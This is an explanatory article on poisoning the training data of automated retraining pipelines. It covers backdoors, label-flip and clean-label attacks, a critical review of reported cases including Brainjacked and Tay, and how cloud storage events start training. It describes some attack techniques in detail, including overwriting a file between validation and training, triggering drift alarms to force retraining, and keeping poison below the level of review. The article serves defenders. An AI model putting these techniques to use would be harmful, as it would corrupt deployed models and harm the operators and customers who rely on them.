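# Data poisoning of automated machine-learning retraining pipelines

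## What automated retraining and data poisoning are

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour is learned from examples. A training algorithm reads the examples, adjusts the model's numerical parameters (its weights) until the outputs fit them, and saves the result to a file. A bank's fraud detector, for example, is trained on past payments that people have labelled fraudulent or legitimate. Many organisations now repeat this process automatically, which is called continuous training. New examples arrive in storage, software trains a new version of the model, and the new version goes into service, sometimes without anyone checking it first.

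Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data to change what the trained model does. An automated retraining pipeline is exposed to it through the training-data store, the storage (usually a cloud bucket) from which training jobs read. If every new file triggers retraining and deployment, a person who can write to that store can alter the production model without permission to start a training job or deploy anything. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with the US National Security Agency and four other agencies, explains that a model learns its decision rules from its training data, so anyone who can tamper with the data can tamper with the rules.

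### Why operators retrain deployed models

A deployed model stays fixed after training while the world it describes keeps changing. This mismatch is usually called data drift, a change in the statistical properties of the inputs. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists some everyday causes: an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres, a type of malware that did not exist when the model was trained, and a company merger that changes who opens which files, so that a security model flags ordinary work as a threat. The damage tends to start small and grow, and the agencies treat it as normal degradation that regular updates should address.

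How often models are retrained varies widely. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to automating machine-learning systems, describes teams that do everything by hand and release a new model only a couple of times a year. *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), an analysis of pipelines in industrial use, found that most produced one model a day and that a few trained close to a thousand. People cannot review that many models a day, and *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) states that when models change this often, software has to manage them because a data scientist cannot do so manually.

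The cost of retraining rises with both its frequency and the amount of data, which makes training from scratch every time impractical on a growing dataset (Böther, 2023, *Modyn*). A common way to save computation is a warm start, in which training begins from the previous model's weights. However, the new model can then inherit unwanted behavior from the old one.

Google Cloud lists five triggers for a new pipeline run: a manual request, a schedule, new data, a drop in the model's performance, and a marked shift in the data. The new-data trigger matters most here because it lets someone start the whole pipeline by saving a file.

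### The stages of a continuous-training pipeline

Products differ in their details, but the sequence is fairly standard. The table follows one batch of data through it.

| Stage | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Records from source systems | A new or overwritten file in the training-data store |
| Data validation | The file and a description of its expected format | A decision to continue or stop, with any anomalies |
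| Preparation | The validated file | Datasets for training and testing |
| Training | The training dataset, the training code and, in a warm start, the old weights | A model file |
| Testing | The new model, test data and the current model's scores | New scores and a pass or fail |
| Registration | The model file's location and its scores | An entry in the model registry |
| Deployment | The registry entry and the model file | A live endpoint, the address to which applications send inputs for prediction |
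| Monitoring | Live inputs and predictions | Alerts and, in some systems, a request for another run |

Data validation can trigger retraining as well as stop it. Google Cloud advises stopping the pipeline for investigation if columns are missing or values fall outside the expected set. If the format is fine but the statistics have changed significantly, it advises retraining so that the model catches up. This makes sense when only real-world changes affect the data, but a large shift can count in favour of retraining even if an attacker caused it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre, by contrast, says that abrupt and dramatic change suggests an attack, while gradual change suggests drift. These are only rules of thumb, because a real wave of fraud can change the data abruptly and an attacker can change it slowly.

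During preparation, the software usually splits the data into training data and test data. If both come from the newly arrived file, tampered rows can end up in the test data too. A holdout set, which is labelled data kept out of training and used to test the model, is a more independent check when it comes from outside that file.

The training job then reads its input from a storage location. In the design that Amazon's cloud division sets out in AWS's *Automation pipelines*, the training service takes data from S3, Amazon's file storage, and saves the finished model to an output bucket there. Unless the operator adds a check, the job trains on whatever the location contains at that moment. One possible check is a manifest, a list of the exact files, versions and hashes that make up an approved dataset. (A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any edit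 to the file changes it.)

The new model must then pass the promotion gate, a test or approval, before it replaces the one in production. Google Cloud recommends promoting a model only if it outperforms the current one, and also checking that it performs consistently across segments of the data, because a model can improve overall and still do badly in one region. A trial on live traffic follows these checks. *Towards Secure MLOps* (Patel, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on such pipelines, describes a gate that combines automated evaluation with manual review.

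The model registry is the catalogue of trained versions from which deployments are made. In the AWS design, each entry holds the location of the model file, the software image that runs it and the permissions under which it runs. A separate workflow deploys models to production and can include an approval step before release, which a fully automatic pipeline omits.

Well-kept pipelines also record the lineage of each model version, meaning the data, code and earlier model that produced it. Google Cloud recommends logging each run's parameters, who or what started it, where the prepared data is stored, and which model came before, in case the operator needs to roll back. Teams keep these records mostly for debugging, but they also serve as evidence after a poisoning.

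### A hypothetical fraud classifier

Later sections use the following invented example. A payments company runs a classifier that marks each payment as fraudulent or legitimate. Its training file has 1,000,000 rows, one per past payment. Each row includes details such as the amount, time and merchant, plus a label recording whether the payment turned out to be fraud. A separate holdout set has 100,000 rows. Any change to the training file starts a new training run, and the new model automatically replaces the one in production unless its accuracy on the holdout set is more than 0.5 percentage points lower.

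On 100,000 rows, that allowance comes to 500 extra mistakes. The rule is looser than the one Google Cloud recommends, but it is defensible. Scores vary slightly from one training run to the next, and a model that has learned this month's fraud may do slightly worse on older holdout rows. A company that required every new model to score higher than the last might keep an outdated one for weeks.

### The three aims of data poisoning

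*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Someone who can overwrite a whole file can also delete rows, which counts as data poisoning too. The attacker's goals fall into three groups.

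In **general degradation**, the attacker wants the model to be wrong often enough to be useless. The fraud classifier would miss thefts and block honest customers until the company switched it off. Researchers call this availability or indiscriminate poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal it because the drop is large, and that crude versions may need a large percentage of poisoned samples. The promotion gate in the example is a reasonable defence against this aim.

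In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model misjudge a few chosen inputs without changing how it handles others. For example, a fraud classifier might accept payments to one merchant as legitimate while treating all other payments as before. A variant targets a whole subpopulation, such as all payments that share certain features.

A **backdoor** is learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker. In BadNets, the 2017 paper that introduced the attack, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a chosen class. The trained classifier then assigned images with the patch to that class. For the fraud model, the pattern might be an unusual combination of individually valid field values. The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of inputs with the pattern that produce the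 attacker's intended output.

Vassilev and colleagues identify backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at prediction time, since someone has to present the backdoor pattern to the finished model. That could be hard with a medical scanner, but with a payment system it may take little more than making a payment.

Engineers use "trigger" for whatever starts a pipeline, as in Google Cloud's "ML pipeline triggers" and Böther's comparison of "triggering policies" for retraining. Researchers on poisoning use the same word for the pattern that sets off a backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses the term "backdoor trigger". An attack on an automated pipeline can involve both, so from here on, a *storage trigger* is a rule that starts the pipeline when a file is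 created or overwritten in the training-data store, and an *activation pattern* is the input pattern that sets off a backdoor.

### Changing labels and leaving them clean

An attacker can pursue each of these aims in more than one way. In a label-flip attack, the attacker changes the labels but not the inputs, so that a row describing a theft is now labelled "legitimate". In a clean-label attack, the attacker keeps the labels and changes the inputs slightly enough to "preserve the original semantics", in the words of Cinà and colleagues. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adds a category for attacks that alter both inputs and labels or invent whole samples, and places most backdoors there.

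Clean-label methods exist because attackers often do not control the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anybody can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus signatures or another outside method determine its label. Because of this restriction, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples.

A person with write access to the fraud classifier's training file can change the labels as well as the inputs, because both are in the same rows. Clean-label poisoning still matters when the attacker is a customer who can only make payments and cannot control how the company labels them, or when an attacker with full access expects someone to spot-check the labels. It is less certain how well the published methods would work on payment records. Nearly all the targeted clean-label attacks that Vassilev and colleagues review have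 been tried only on images, where tiny changes to pixels are easy to make and hard to see. However, Severi and colleagues built clean-label backdoors against malware classifiers for Windows programs, PDF files and Android apps, which is some evidence that such attacks can work on other kinds of data.

### Attacks on the model file and on its inputs

Model poisoning can produce the same wrong answer as data poisoning, but the attacker alters the trained model directly, for example by tampering with its weights. This requires access to the model file or the training process, which write permission on the training data may not provide. A hash or digital signature can expose a model file that somebody swapped after training, but it doesn't detect data poisoning, because the pipeline itself produced the bad model and the signature is genuine.

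In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and searches at prediction time for an input it already gets wrong, such as a fraudulent payment made to look routine. A backdoor attack also uses a special input, but the activation pattern in that input works only because the attacker changed the training data earlier. Retraining from scratch on clean data should therefore remove a backdoor, but it generally would not prevent evasion.

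### Early work

Poisoning began in computer security, before the current wave of AI. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues used fabricated network traffic to mislead Polygraph, a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Zhao and colleagues instead credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing the idea. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters with spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate email, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. BadNets introduced backdoors in 2017. Other researchers targeted retraining itself, in systems that detect attacks on industrial plants. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant to keep up with slow changes in its equipment. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected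 can make the detector miss a real attack later.

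## Reported cases of poisoned retraining data

Most of the early attacks were experiments by researchers. Real incidents are much harder to find, and only one published case seems to involve an outsider overwriting a training file and an automated pipeline then retraining a model on it. Mitiga, a cloud-security company, investigated the attack for a customer and described it in *Planting false realities in the AI training pipeline* (February 2026), calling it "Brainjacked". In the better-known cases, such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay, attackers used the same inputs as everyone else and did not access the stored training data.

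### The Brainjacked incident

The victim ran a web portal where customers uploaded documents for AI-assisted summaries and analysis. The portal saved a copy of each upload in cloud storage, at a location based partly on the file name the customer supplied. It did not check those names properly, so an attacker could supply one that made the portal save the file somewhere else. This flaw, called path traversal, is an old and common weakness in web applications and is unrelated to machine learning.

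The portal ran under a cloud identity that could write to the bucket holding the company's training data, as well as the portal's own files. According to Mitiga, the attacker used the flaw to replace a production training file with an altered copy. In this account, the attacker never logs in to the training system or touches the model file.

The attacker mislabeled a small percentage of records in the altered copy to shift the model's answers in selected edge cases without an obvious drop in overall accuracy. The copy also contained an activation pattern, which was a rare combination of feature values. Mitiga says the attacker kept the changes small so that they would probably pass routine reviews and automated checks.

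The new file triggered retraining in SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and hosting models, and the resulting model went live. When the attacker sent the model requests containing the rare combination, it returned the attacker's chosen class with high confidence. Mitiga says an attacker could use this to force false positives and false negatives in business decisions. The odd but consistent answers could also serve as a covert signal, presumably confirming that the backdoor was in place.

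For the payments company in the earlier example, the equivalent would be a receipt-upload form that could also write to the training file.

### How far to trust the account

Each step is plausible because path traversal is common, cloud identities often have more permissions than they need, and starting a training job when a file arrives is a standard feature. But all the evidence that this attack happened as described comes from Mitiga.

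Mitiga sells protection against such attacks, and its article ends by inviting readers to learn how to prepare for them. The company doesn't name the victim. It says it "anonymized and generalized" some technical and organisational details, but maintains that the attack chain comes directly from a live incident. Readers can't tell which details it changed. There appears to be no independent account of the attack from the victim or a second investigator.

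The article also has almost no numbers. Mitiga gives no date for the attack, no attack success rate, and no poison rate more exact than "a small percentage". It does not compare the model's accuracy before and after the attack, or say how long the poisoned model was in service or whether any real decision went wrong. It also does not explain how anyone noticed the backdoor, which may be the most unfortunate omission, because other operators would want to know how to catch one designed to escape notice.

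Mitiga also gives two versions of what started the retraining. In its summary, it says the tampered file triggered "the next scheduled training job", but in its detailed description, a storage event launched a job automatically when the file changed. The summary may be loosely worded, or the pipeline may have used both mechanisms. A schedule can leave defenders hours or days to spot the overwritten file, while a storage trigger leaves very little time.

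Mitiga also does not explain how the attacker obtained the original data or learned where the pipeline kept it. The attacker would need to know the location, and would need the original file or something very close to it to make a copy that differs in only a few records. Mitiga mentions only write permission for the portal, but the attacker may have read the data through some other weakness or had inside knowledge.

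The least supported claim is that such backdoors "survive model updates and drift detection". Mitiga describes only the retraining run that created the backdoor and reports no test of any later model. If the poisoned file stayed in the bucket, later runs would recreate the backdoor. A backdoor that persisted after the company restored the clean file would be a much stronger finding, but Mitiga does not report one. The claim about drift detection is more plausible, because a few requests with an unusual combination of values would barely change the overall statistics. However, Mitiga gives no measurements, and it includes drift monitoring among its recommended controls.

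Brainjacked is reasonable evidence that an attacker can use an ordinary web flaw to reach a production model. It provides little evidence of how well the backdoor worked or how long it would have lasted.

### Attacks through a system's ordinary inputs

Attackers can try to poison a system that learns from its users by using it, without access to storage. In the known cases, there is good evidence of what the attackers did but much weaker evidence that a model learned the wrong thing.

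In March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot meant to learn language from the people who talked to it on Twitter and other services. In less than a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists, and Microsoft shut it down. CNN (2016) reported that users could make Tay post anything by telling it to "repeat after me", and that others had tricked it into agreeing with hateful statements. Fortune (2016) traced many of the culprits to the message boards 4chan and 8chan.

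Tay's offensive tweets are a matter of public record, but it is less clear that Tay learned to write them. A bot that repeats a sentence on command has a badly designed feature, but its model need not have changed. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says that Tay used its conversations as training data and later repeated the abuse unprompted to innocent users. Unprompted abuse would be better evidence of learning, although a chatbot can also produce offensive text because of its original training data.

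Microsoft's statements don't establish whether Tay learned from users' messages or simply repeated them. A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills", which fits simple repetition at least as well as learning. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, then admitted to a "critical oversight" without saying what it was. PCWorld reported only that "many believe" Tay had learned the phrases it repeated. Although Tay is a standard example of data poisoning, the claim that it was poisoned is an inference.

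The label-flip attacks on Gmail's spam filter are a clearer case of people trying to corrupt training data. Any user can mark a message as "not spam", and that click can become a label for the filter to learn from. Google's Elie Bursztein explained in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as legitimate to shift the filter's boundary. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

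Google could see the false reports directly but had to infer their purpose. That inference is fairly safe, although the spammers may also have hoped to improve their standing in the reputation system that Gmail uses alongside its classifiers. Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts let more spam through.

The 2008 laboratory attack on the spam filter SpamBayes shows why the attempts were worth taking seriously. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the filter useless by controlling just 1% of its training messages. That figure can't be applied to Gmail, because Gmail combined several classifiers with other systems, and 1% of its training data would presumably be an enormous number of messages.

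Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply. Such a limit works for feedback because each report comes from an identifiable account. It would not have helped the victim in Brainjacked, where the attacker replaced the finished training file, bypassing any limit on individual contributors.

The VirusTotal case has the weakest evidence of poisoning. VirusTotal is a service where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how different antivirus products classify it. In an ATLAS entry dated 2020, MITRE says that researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware. Somebody had uploaded many samples within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The researchers found that someone had used a code-rewriting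 tool to produce variants of one piece of ransomware. Most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus vendors began to classify them as ransomware.

MITRE concludes from this that the variants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise the family. That may be right, but the vendors' existing detectors could have flagged the files without retraining, because the files resembled the original. MITRE does not report that any model became worse at recognising working ransomware or started to block harmless programs. It lists no references for the case and gives the attacker as unknown. The motive is also unclear, and someone testing the code-rewriting tool might have left the same traces.

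ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* covers research on the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian propaganda websites and social media accounts that has tried to make AI models repeat its claims. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. However, a chatbot that searches the web can cite a page that was never in its training data, so the citations alone do not show that the network poisoned a model.

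### How often this happens

Nobody seems to know how often data poisoning occurs. *Data poisoning*, a page from the security vendor Vectra AI, states that none of the analyst and survey sources the company checked gives an incidence figure. Security vendors are not neutral on this subject, but they would have reason to quote an alarming figure if they had found one.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, a rough guide to what has become public, contained 68 case studies by the end of July 2026. At least 47 were exercises, mostly demonstrations by researchers, and at least 18 were incidents. MITRE describes only two of those 18, Tay and VirusTotal, as involving poisoned training data. Brainjacked and the Gmail campaigns are not among them.

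In another of the 18 incidents, in 2020, an outside researcher got into a private code repository belonging to Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, because a configuration error let anyone register an account. The repository held keys to cloud storage containing 70,000 video samples. MITRE points out that an attacker with access to training data could have made the deployed model misclassify whatever they chose, but does not report that anyone changed the data.

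Two cases out of 18 cannot be read as a rate of attack, because ATLAS is a collection of cases without a count of the pipelines that ran for years without trouble. The total also depends on how data poisoning is defined. Bursztein includes a 2017 campaign in which 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's ranking in app stores. Bad ratings can lower an app's ranking without retraining any model, so a narrower definition would exclude that campaign.

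The attacks that matter most here are also likely to go unreported. Tay's failure was public, and the Gmail and VirusTotal cases both involved conspicuous surges of activity. A careful backdoor produces neither, and because the model passes its usual tests, the operator has no reason to investigate. If a thief used a backdoor in the fraud classifier for a dozen payments a month, the company would see a dozen more missed frauds than usual and might attribute them to drift. By the time anyone investigated, a newer file might have replaced the poisoned one. A company that did find the cause might still prefer not to publish it, and the only known victim of this kind of attack remains anonymous.

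There may not be many hidden cases, because attackers who get into a company's cloud systems may prefer attacks that make money sooner. In the ShadowRay incident, for example, attackers exploited exposed clusters of machines running AI workloads for at least seven months, and MITRE describes the harm as stolen computing power and information. However, stolen computing power is also easier to detect than a few changed labels, because it shows up on the company's bill.

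Red teams, who attack systems with permission to test them, have poisoned models on commercial cloud platforms, including in Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*. Lack of opportunity is therefore not a good explanation for why so few cases have been reported. The Gmail campaigns suggest that a large email provider routinely faces attempts to poison its user feedback. The only account of overwritten training files comes from one vendor, which is too little evidence to tell whether the attack is rare or rarely noticed.

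## How a file upload starts training and deployment

In the Brainjacked case, saving a file was enough to start a training run. Cloud providers offer this as a convenience. AWS's *New options to trigger Amazon SageMaker Pipeline executions* (2021) announced that Amazon had connected its pipeline service to its event service. Its first example of an event that could start a pipeline was the upload of a new training file. The risk is easy to miss because nobody explicitly gives the person who writes the file any power over the model.

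### From upload to live model on Amazon

Amazon's documentation describes roughly this sequence:

1. Someone saves a file in an S3 bucket. S3 sends an "Object Created" message to EventBridge, a service that passes messages between other cloud services.
2. EventBridge compares the message with the operator's rules. A rule can name a bucket and the beginning of a file path, and it can also filter by size or file extension. As AWS re:Post's *How do I create and troubleshoot an EventBridge rule* explains, every field in the rule has to match.
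3. If the rule matches, EventBridge starts the pipeline. It does so under a role, which is a set of permissions that a service can use on the owner's behalf. According to AWS's *Schedule Pipeline Runs*, this role must include permission to start pipelines, and the EventBridge console can create it automatically.
4. The training job reads its data from S3 under the training service's own role.
5. The pipeline registers the finished model as a new version, as AWS's *Model registry* describes, and the deployment workflow then puts it into service, with or without an approval step.

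An upload does not start a pipeline by default. S3 sends nothing to EventBridge until someone turns on delivery for the bucket, according to *How to use EventBridge instead of S3 Bucket Notifications*, a help page from the security-monitoring vendor Panther. The operator then has to write a rule with the pipeline as its target. An attacker who can only write files therefore cannot start a pipeline unless the operator has already connected uploads to it. The operator can find its exposed pipelines by listing the rules that target them.

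### What the event message contains

AWS's *EventBridge event message structure* gives these fields for a newly created file:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `version`, `id` | The message format and a unique identifier for the event |
| `detail-type`, `source` | "Object Created", and S3 as the sender |
| `account`, `region`, `resources` | The bucket owner's account number, the bucket's region and its full identifier |
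| `time` | When the event occurred |
| `bucket`, `key` | The names of the bucket and the file |
| `size`, `etag` | The file's size and a tag that changes when its contents change |
| `version-id` | The stored version of the file, if the bucket keeps versions |
| `sequencer` | A value for putting events on the same file in order |
| `request-id`, `requester`, `source-ip-address` | The write request's identifier, the account or Amazon service that made it, and the internet address it came from |
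| `reason` | The kind of request, such as an upload or a copy |

The message is good evidence that someone wrote a certain file at a certain time, but it does not establish that the writer had authority to change the model or that anyone approved the contents. The `requester` field holds only an account number or the name of an Amazon service, so it does not identify a person or program. If the Brainjacked victim ran its portal and its training in the same account, the message would have shown the company's own account number, just as it would for an ordinary upload by the data team.

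If an operator sends events through CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its services, the messages include details of the identity behind each request, according to AWS re:Post. A rule could then respond only to the program that normally loads the data. Such a rule would probably have ignored the portal's write in Brainjacked, but the altered file would have stayed in the bucket. The next approved upload could have started a run that read the altered file, unless that upload replaced it.

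Recording who added the data achieves little if the pipeline never uses that information. In Google Cloud's tutorial *Build a pipeline for continuous model training*, which trains a model to predict taxi fares, a small program runs whenever someone inserts data into a table. The program logs the email address of the account that inserted the data, then checks only that at least one row was added before it starts the pipeline.

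### How write permission becomes permission to retrain

Suppose the payments company's receipt-upload form can write to the training bucket but has no permission to start a pipeline. If an attacker used the form's identity to call the pipeline directly, Amazon would refuse the request. But if the attacker saves a file to the bucket, EventBridge uses its own role to start the pipeline. No step checks whether the form, or the person using it, is allowed to retrain the model.

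Security engineers call this a confused-deputy problem. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* defines it as one in which an entity without permission for an action can coerce a more privileged entity to perform it. EventBridge is the deputy here, and in a fully automatic pipeline the deployment workflow is a second deputy.

EventBridge does what the operator configured it to do. When the data-loading program saves a file, "confused" is the wrong word for EventBridge, because the operator meant that program to start training. The receipt form can also start training, but only because it can write to the same place, and whoever gave it that permission was probably thinking about storing receipts.

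Amazon's usual remedy does not help much here. AWS's *Cross-service confused deputy prevention* recommends conditions that check which account and resource a request comes from, which helps stop an outsider from using an Amazon service to reach another customer's resources. In a poisoned pipeline, the event comes from the right bucket in the right account, and the company's own rule handles it, so the checks would pass.

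A better approach is to treat write permission on the watched path as permission to retrain the model, and also to deploy it if deployment is automatic. The operator can then give fewer people and systems write access, or change what a write can start. AWS's *Amazon S3 Event Notifications* warns that a process can loop if it writes to the bucket that triggers it, and suggests using two buckets or limiting the trigger to a path for incoming files. Using two buckets would also help with security if outside systems could write only to the first, where a new file would start only a checking step. Training would read from the second, where only the checking step could write.

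### The gap between check and use

An upload event describes one version of a file, but the training job may read another, a weakness known as a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. According to AWS's *S3DataSource* reference page, the operator specifies S3 training inputs with either the beginning of a path or a list of file names, called a manifest. With a path, the job reads every file whose name starts that way. A manifest has no field for versions or hashes, so it fixes which file names the job reads but not what the files contain.

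Suppose the payments company's data team uploads a clean training file at 2:00. The upload starts the pipeline, and a validation step reads the file and passes it at 2:02. An attacker overwrites the file at 2:03. The training job starts at 2:05 and reads the altered version. The records for this run would accurately show a legitimate upload and a successful validation. The attacker's write would start a second run, in which validation might reject the file, but by then the first run could already be producing a poisoned model.

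The attacker could also restore the clean file after training has read the altered one. In a pipeline that runs on a schedule, this would hide the change from anyone who looks only at the current file, although a bucket that keeps versions should still hold the altered copy. With a storage trigger, restoring the clean file would start another run, and if that run trained from scratch, its model would replace the poisoned one. An attacker who wants the effect to last in such a pipeline therefore has a reason to leave the altered file in place, where someone might find it.

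S3 typically delivers an event within seconds, but AWS says it can sometimes take a minute or more. If the receiving service is having problems, EventBridge keeps trying to deliver the event for up to 24 hours, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon EventBridge*. A run that starts a day late reads whatever is under the path when it starts.

Events can also arrive out of order or, rarely, more than once, because S3 guarantees only that each one is delivered at least once. EventBridge can also, rarely, run a rule more than once for a single event. A duplicate mostly wastes computing time, but the second run may read a newer version of the file than the first, even though both trace back to the same event. AWS recommends using the `sequencer` value to recognise duplicates and old events.

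Another problem arises when the rule covers less data than the training job reads. One of AWS re:Post's example rules matches only zip files of at least 15 megabytes. If the training job read everything under the same path, a smaller file would not start a run, but the next run would still include it. In Google's tutorial, only inserting rows starts a run, but the training job randomly samples up to 10,000 rows from the whole table as it stands when the job runs. An edit to an old row would not start a run but could still end up in the next model's training data.

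Operators can close part of this gap. If the bucket keeps versions, the event includes the version ID, and AWS lets a rule copy values from the event into the pipeline's parameters, but only the values the operator chooses. Because the S3 input has no field for a version, the pipeline would also need a step that fetches the exact version and saves it to a new location. AWS re:Post's *s3 dataset versioning with sagemaker* suggests a similar approach, with a separate path for each run based on its ID. This works only if nobody else can write to the new path. The copy also keeps any poison in the original version, so proving that the data was approved requires something more, such as a signed manifest.

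Amazon also lets an operator name a registered dataset as the input, as described in AWS's *DatasetSource*. The dataset's identifier can end in a version number, but doesn't have to. AWS's *Creating assets for model customization in the UI* shows how to register such a dataset from a file in S3. Before relying on the version number, an operator should confirm that registration keeps its own copy of the data, because the number would offer little protection if it pointed to a file that other people could still overwrite.

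### Comparing the ways to start a run

The table compares the ways of starting a pipeline on Amazon, Google and Microsoft's Azure, which offers similar services.

| What starts the run | Typical services | Who can set it off | Delay before training | Time for review before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage or table event | S3 with EventBridge; Google's Eventarc; Azure's Event Grid | Anyone who can write to the watched location | Usually seconds on Amazon, sometimes a minute or more | Almost none |
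| Polling, in which a program regularly looks for changes | A scheduled program on any of the three | Anyone who can write to the location it checks | Up to one interval | What remains of the interval |
| Schedule | EventBridge; Google's pipeline schedules; Azure Machine Learning's schedules | The clock, although a writer can still change the data | Until the set time; EventBridge starts within a minute of it | From the write to the next run |
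| Drift or quality alarm | SageMaker Model Monitor on Amazon; monitoring tools on Google and Azure | Anyone who can shift the measurements far enough | Depends on how often the monitor runs | Little, unless a person sees the alarm first |
| Manual start | The console or programming interface on any of the three | People with permission to start the pipeline | As long as they wait | As long as they choose |

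When training runs on a schedule, the interval between runs is the most time reviewers can have to notice a bad file. The schedule in Google Cloud's tutorial starts training at midnight on the first of each month, so a file could be in storage for weeks before training, but an attacker who knows the schedule can write it five minutes before midnight. To guarantee a review period, the company would have to close the dataset earlier, for example by copying it to a protected location a day before training. One of AWS's examples runs a pipeline every five minutes, which gives reviewers hardly more time than starting it on a storage event would.

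An attacker can indirectly start training in a pipeline that retrains when an alarm goes off because model quality has fallen or the data has shifted. Suppose an attacker has altered the fraud classifier's training file, but the company retrains only after an alarm. The attacker could make a burst of unusual payments to shift the live data and set off the alarm. The retraining meant to correct the drift would then use the altered file.

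A crude attack could cause repeated retraining. If the poisoned model performed badly, the alarm would start another run, which would read the same file and produce another bad model. None of the reported cases involved this method, and it would be easier to notice because staff may see the alarm too. The possibility is still a good reason to send the alarm to a person before it starts a run.

### Automatic promotion, approval and staged rollout

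A poisoned model does not harm customers until it is deployed. Google's taxi-fare pipeline trains a model, uploads it to the registry, evaluates it and sends an email, but does not deploy it. This takes about 30 minutes. If an operator added automatic deployment to a pipeline of that length, an attacker could change live predictions well under an hour after writing the data.

A model's approval status in SageMaker's registry can prevent its deployment. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, a study guide on a personal website, describes a pipeline that deploys only versions that a person has marked "Approved". If a script approved every model instead, the status would offer no protection.

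Some products leave the live model in place unless the customer chooses otherwise. IntelliTrend sells software that looks for unusual behaviour in computer infrastructure. In its *Automatic Training Pipelines*, a new dataset starts retraining if the customer has turned that on, but the new model replaces the old one only if the customer also turns on automatic redeployment. This default is good for security because the customer can automate the slow, routine work without giving up control of the live model.

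IntelliTrend still considers full automation a good choice for its two higher-end products, because their results vary little from one training run to the next. It suggests manual review for the two simpler ones, where a retrained model may raise noticeably different alerts. This advice addresses stability but not poisoning. A model with consistent results could learn the same backdoor from the same altered data every time, so low variation does not remove the need for a security review.

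Where deployment requires manual approval, a reviewer who sees only the accuracy scores will probably approve a backdoored fraud classifier. The reviewer needs to see which file the model came from, who wrote that file and how it differs from the last approved version. Even then, a person who approves a model every day may stop looking carefully.

Many operators also use a staged rollout. In a canary deployment, the new model handles a small share of live traffic while the old one handles the rest. An A/B test also splits traffic between the models, to compare their results. Both methods can expose a model that performs badly in general, and they limit the damage in the meantime. If the new fraud classifier handled 5% of payments, it could misjudge only those payments.

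Backdoors are harder to catch in a limited trial, because ordinary payments will rarely contain the activation pattern. If the trial sent a random 5% of payments to the poisoned model, an attacker who used the pattern would reach that model about once in 20 attempts. The attacker could also wait for the full rollout. A week-long trial would at least give the company that week to notice that someone had overwritten the training file.

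Delaying deployment for review costs money because drift continues while the new model waits. Suppose each extra day of a model's age costs the payments company $100 a day in missed fraud and blocked customers. Holding every new model for one day would keep the model in service a day older than necessary, which would cost about $36,500 a year whether the company retrained daily or monthly. However, daily retraining would require 365 reviews a year, compared with 12 for monthly retraining.

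If a poisoned model would cost the company $500,000 and a reviewer would catch half of such models, the review would save an average of $250,000 per attack. Leaving aside the reviewers' wages, the one-day hold would pay for itself if attacks came more often than about once every seven years. Without incidence figures, nobody can say whether they do. The result also depends heavily on the reviewer's catch rate: if the review caught only one poisoned model in 20, attacks would have to come more than once a year.

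For a fraud classifier or any other model that can make expensive mistakes, a short hold for review before deployment seems worthwhile if the reviewer checks the data as well as the scores. Training can still start automatically, so a tested model is ready when the reviewer begins. The company would also need a faster way to deploy in emergencies, such as a sudden wave of a new kind of fraud. Emergency deployment should still require a named person's approval, because an attacker might be able to create the emergency.

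## Who can change the training data

People outside the data team can usually write to the training-data store, directly or indirectly. They can include someone with a stolen access key, a stranger who finds a flaw in an upload form, and customers whose payments later become training rows.

An attacker who can overwrite old rows can alter or delete data that the company checked long ago. An attacker who can only add rows leaves recent entries, which reviewers can often trace to a source. An attacker who doesn't control the labels has to rely on clean-label methods.

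| Route | What the attacker needs | Old rows | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | A key or token that can write to the store | Can overwrite | Chooses them |
| An application's role | A flaw in a program that can write to the store | Can overwrite if the flaw lets them pick the file | Chooses them if the file contains labels |
| A broad default role | Control of any program that runs under it | Can overwrite | Chooses them |
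| Data-team insider | Their normal access | Can overwrite | Chooses them |
| Labelling contractor | Their normal access | Can relabel only the rows they work on | Chooses them, but not the inputs |
| Upstream database or feed | Control of records the pipeline imports | Can change them if the pipeline re-reads its history | Chooses them if the feed supplies them |
| Website listed in a dataset | Ownership of the website | Can replace content at the listed addresses | Usually cannot change them |
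| Ordinary use | A customer account, or sometimes nothing | Usually adds only | Sometimes chooses them, through feedback |

### Stolen credentials

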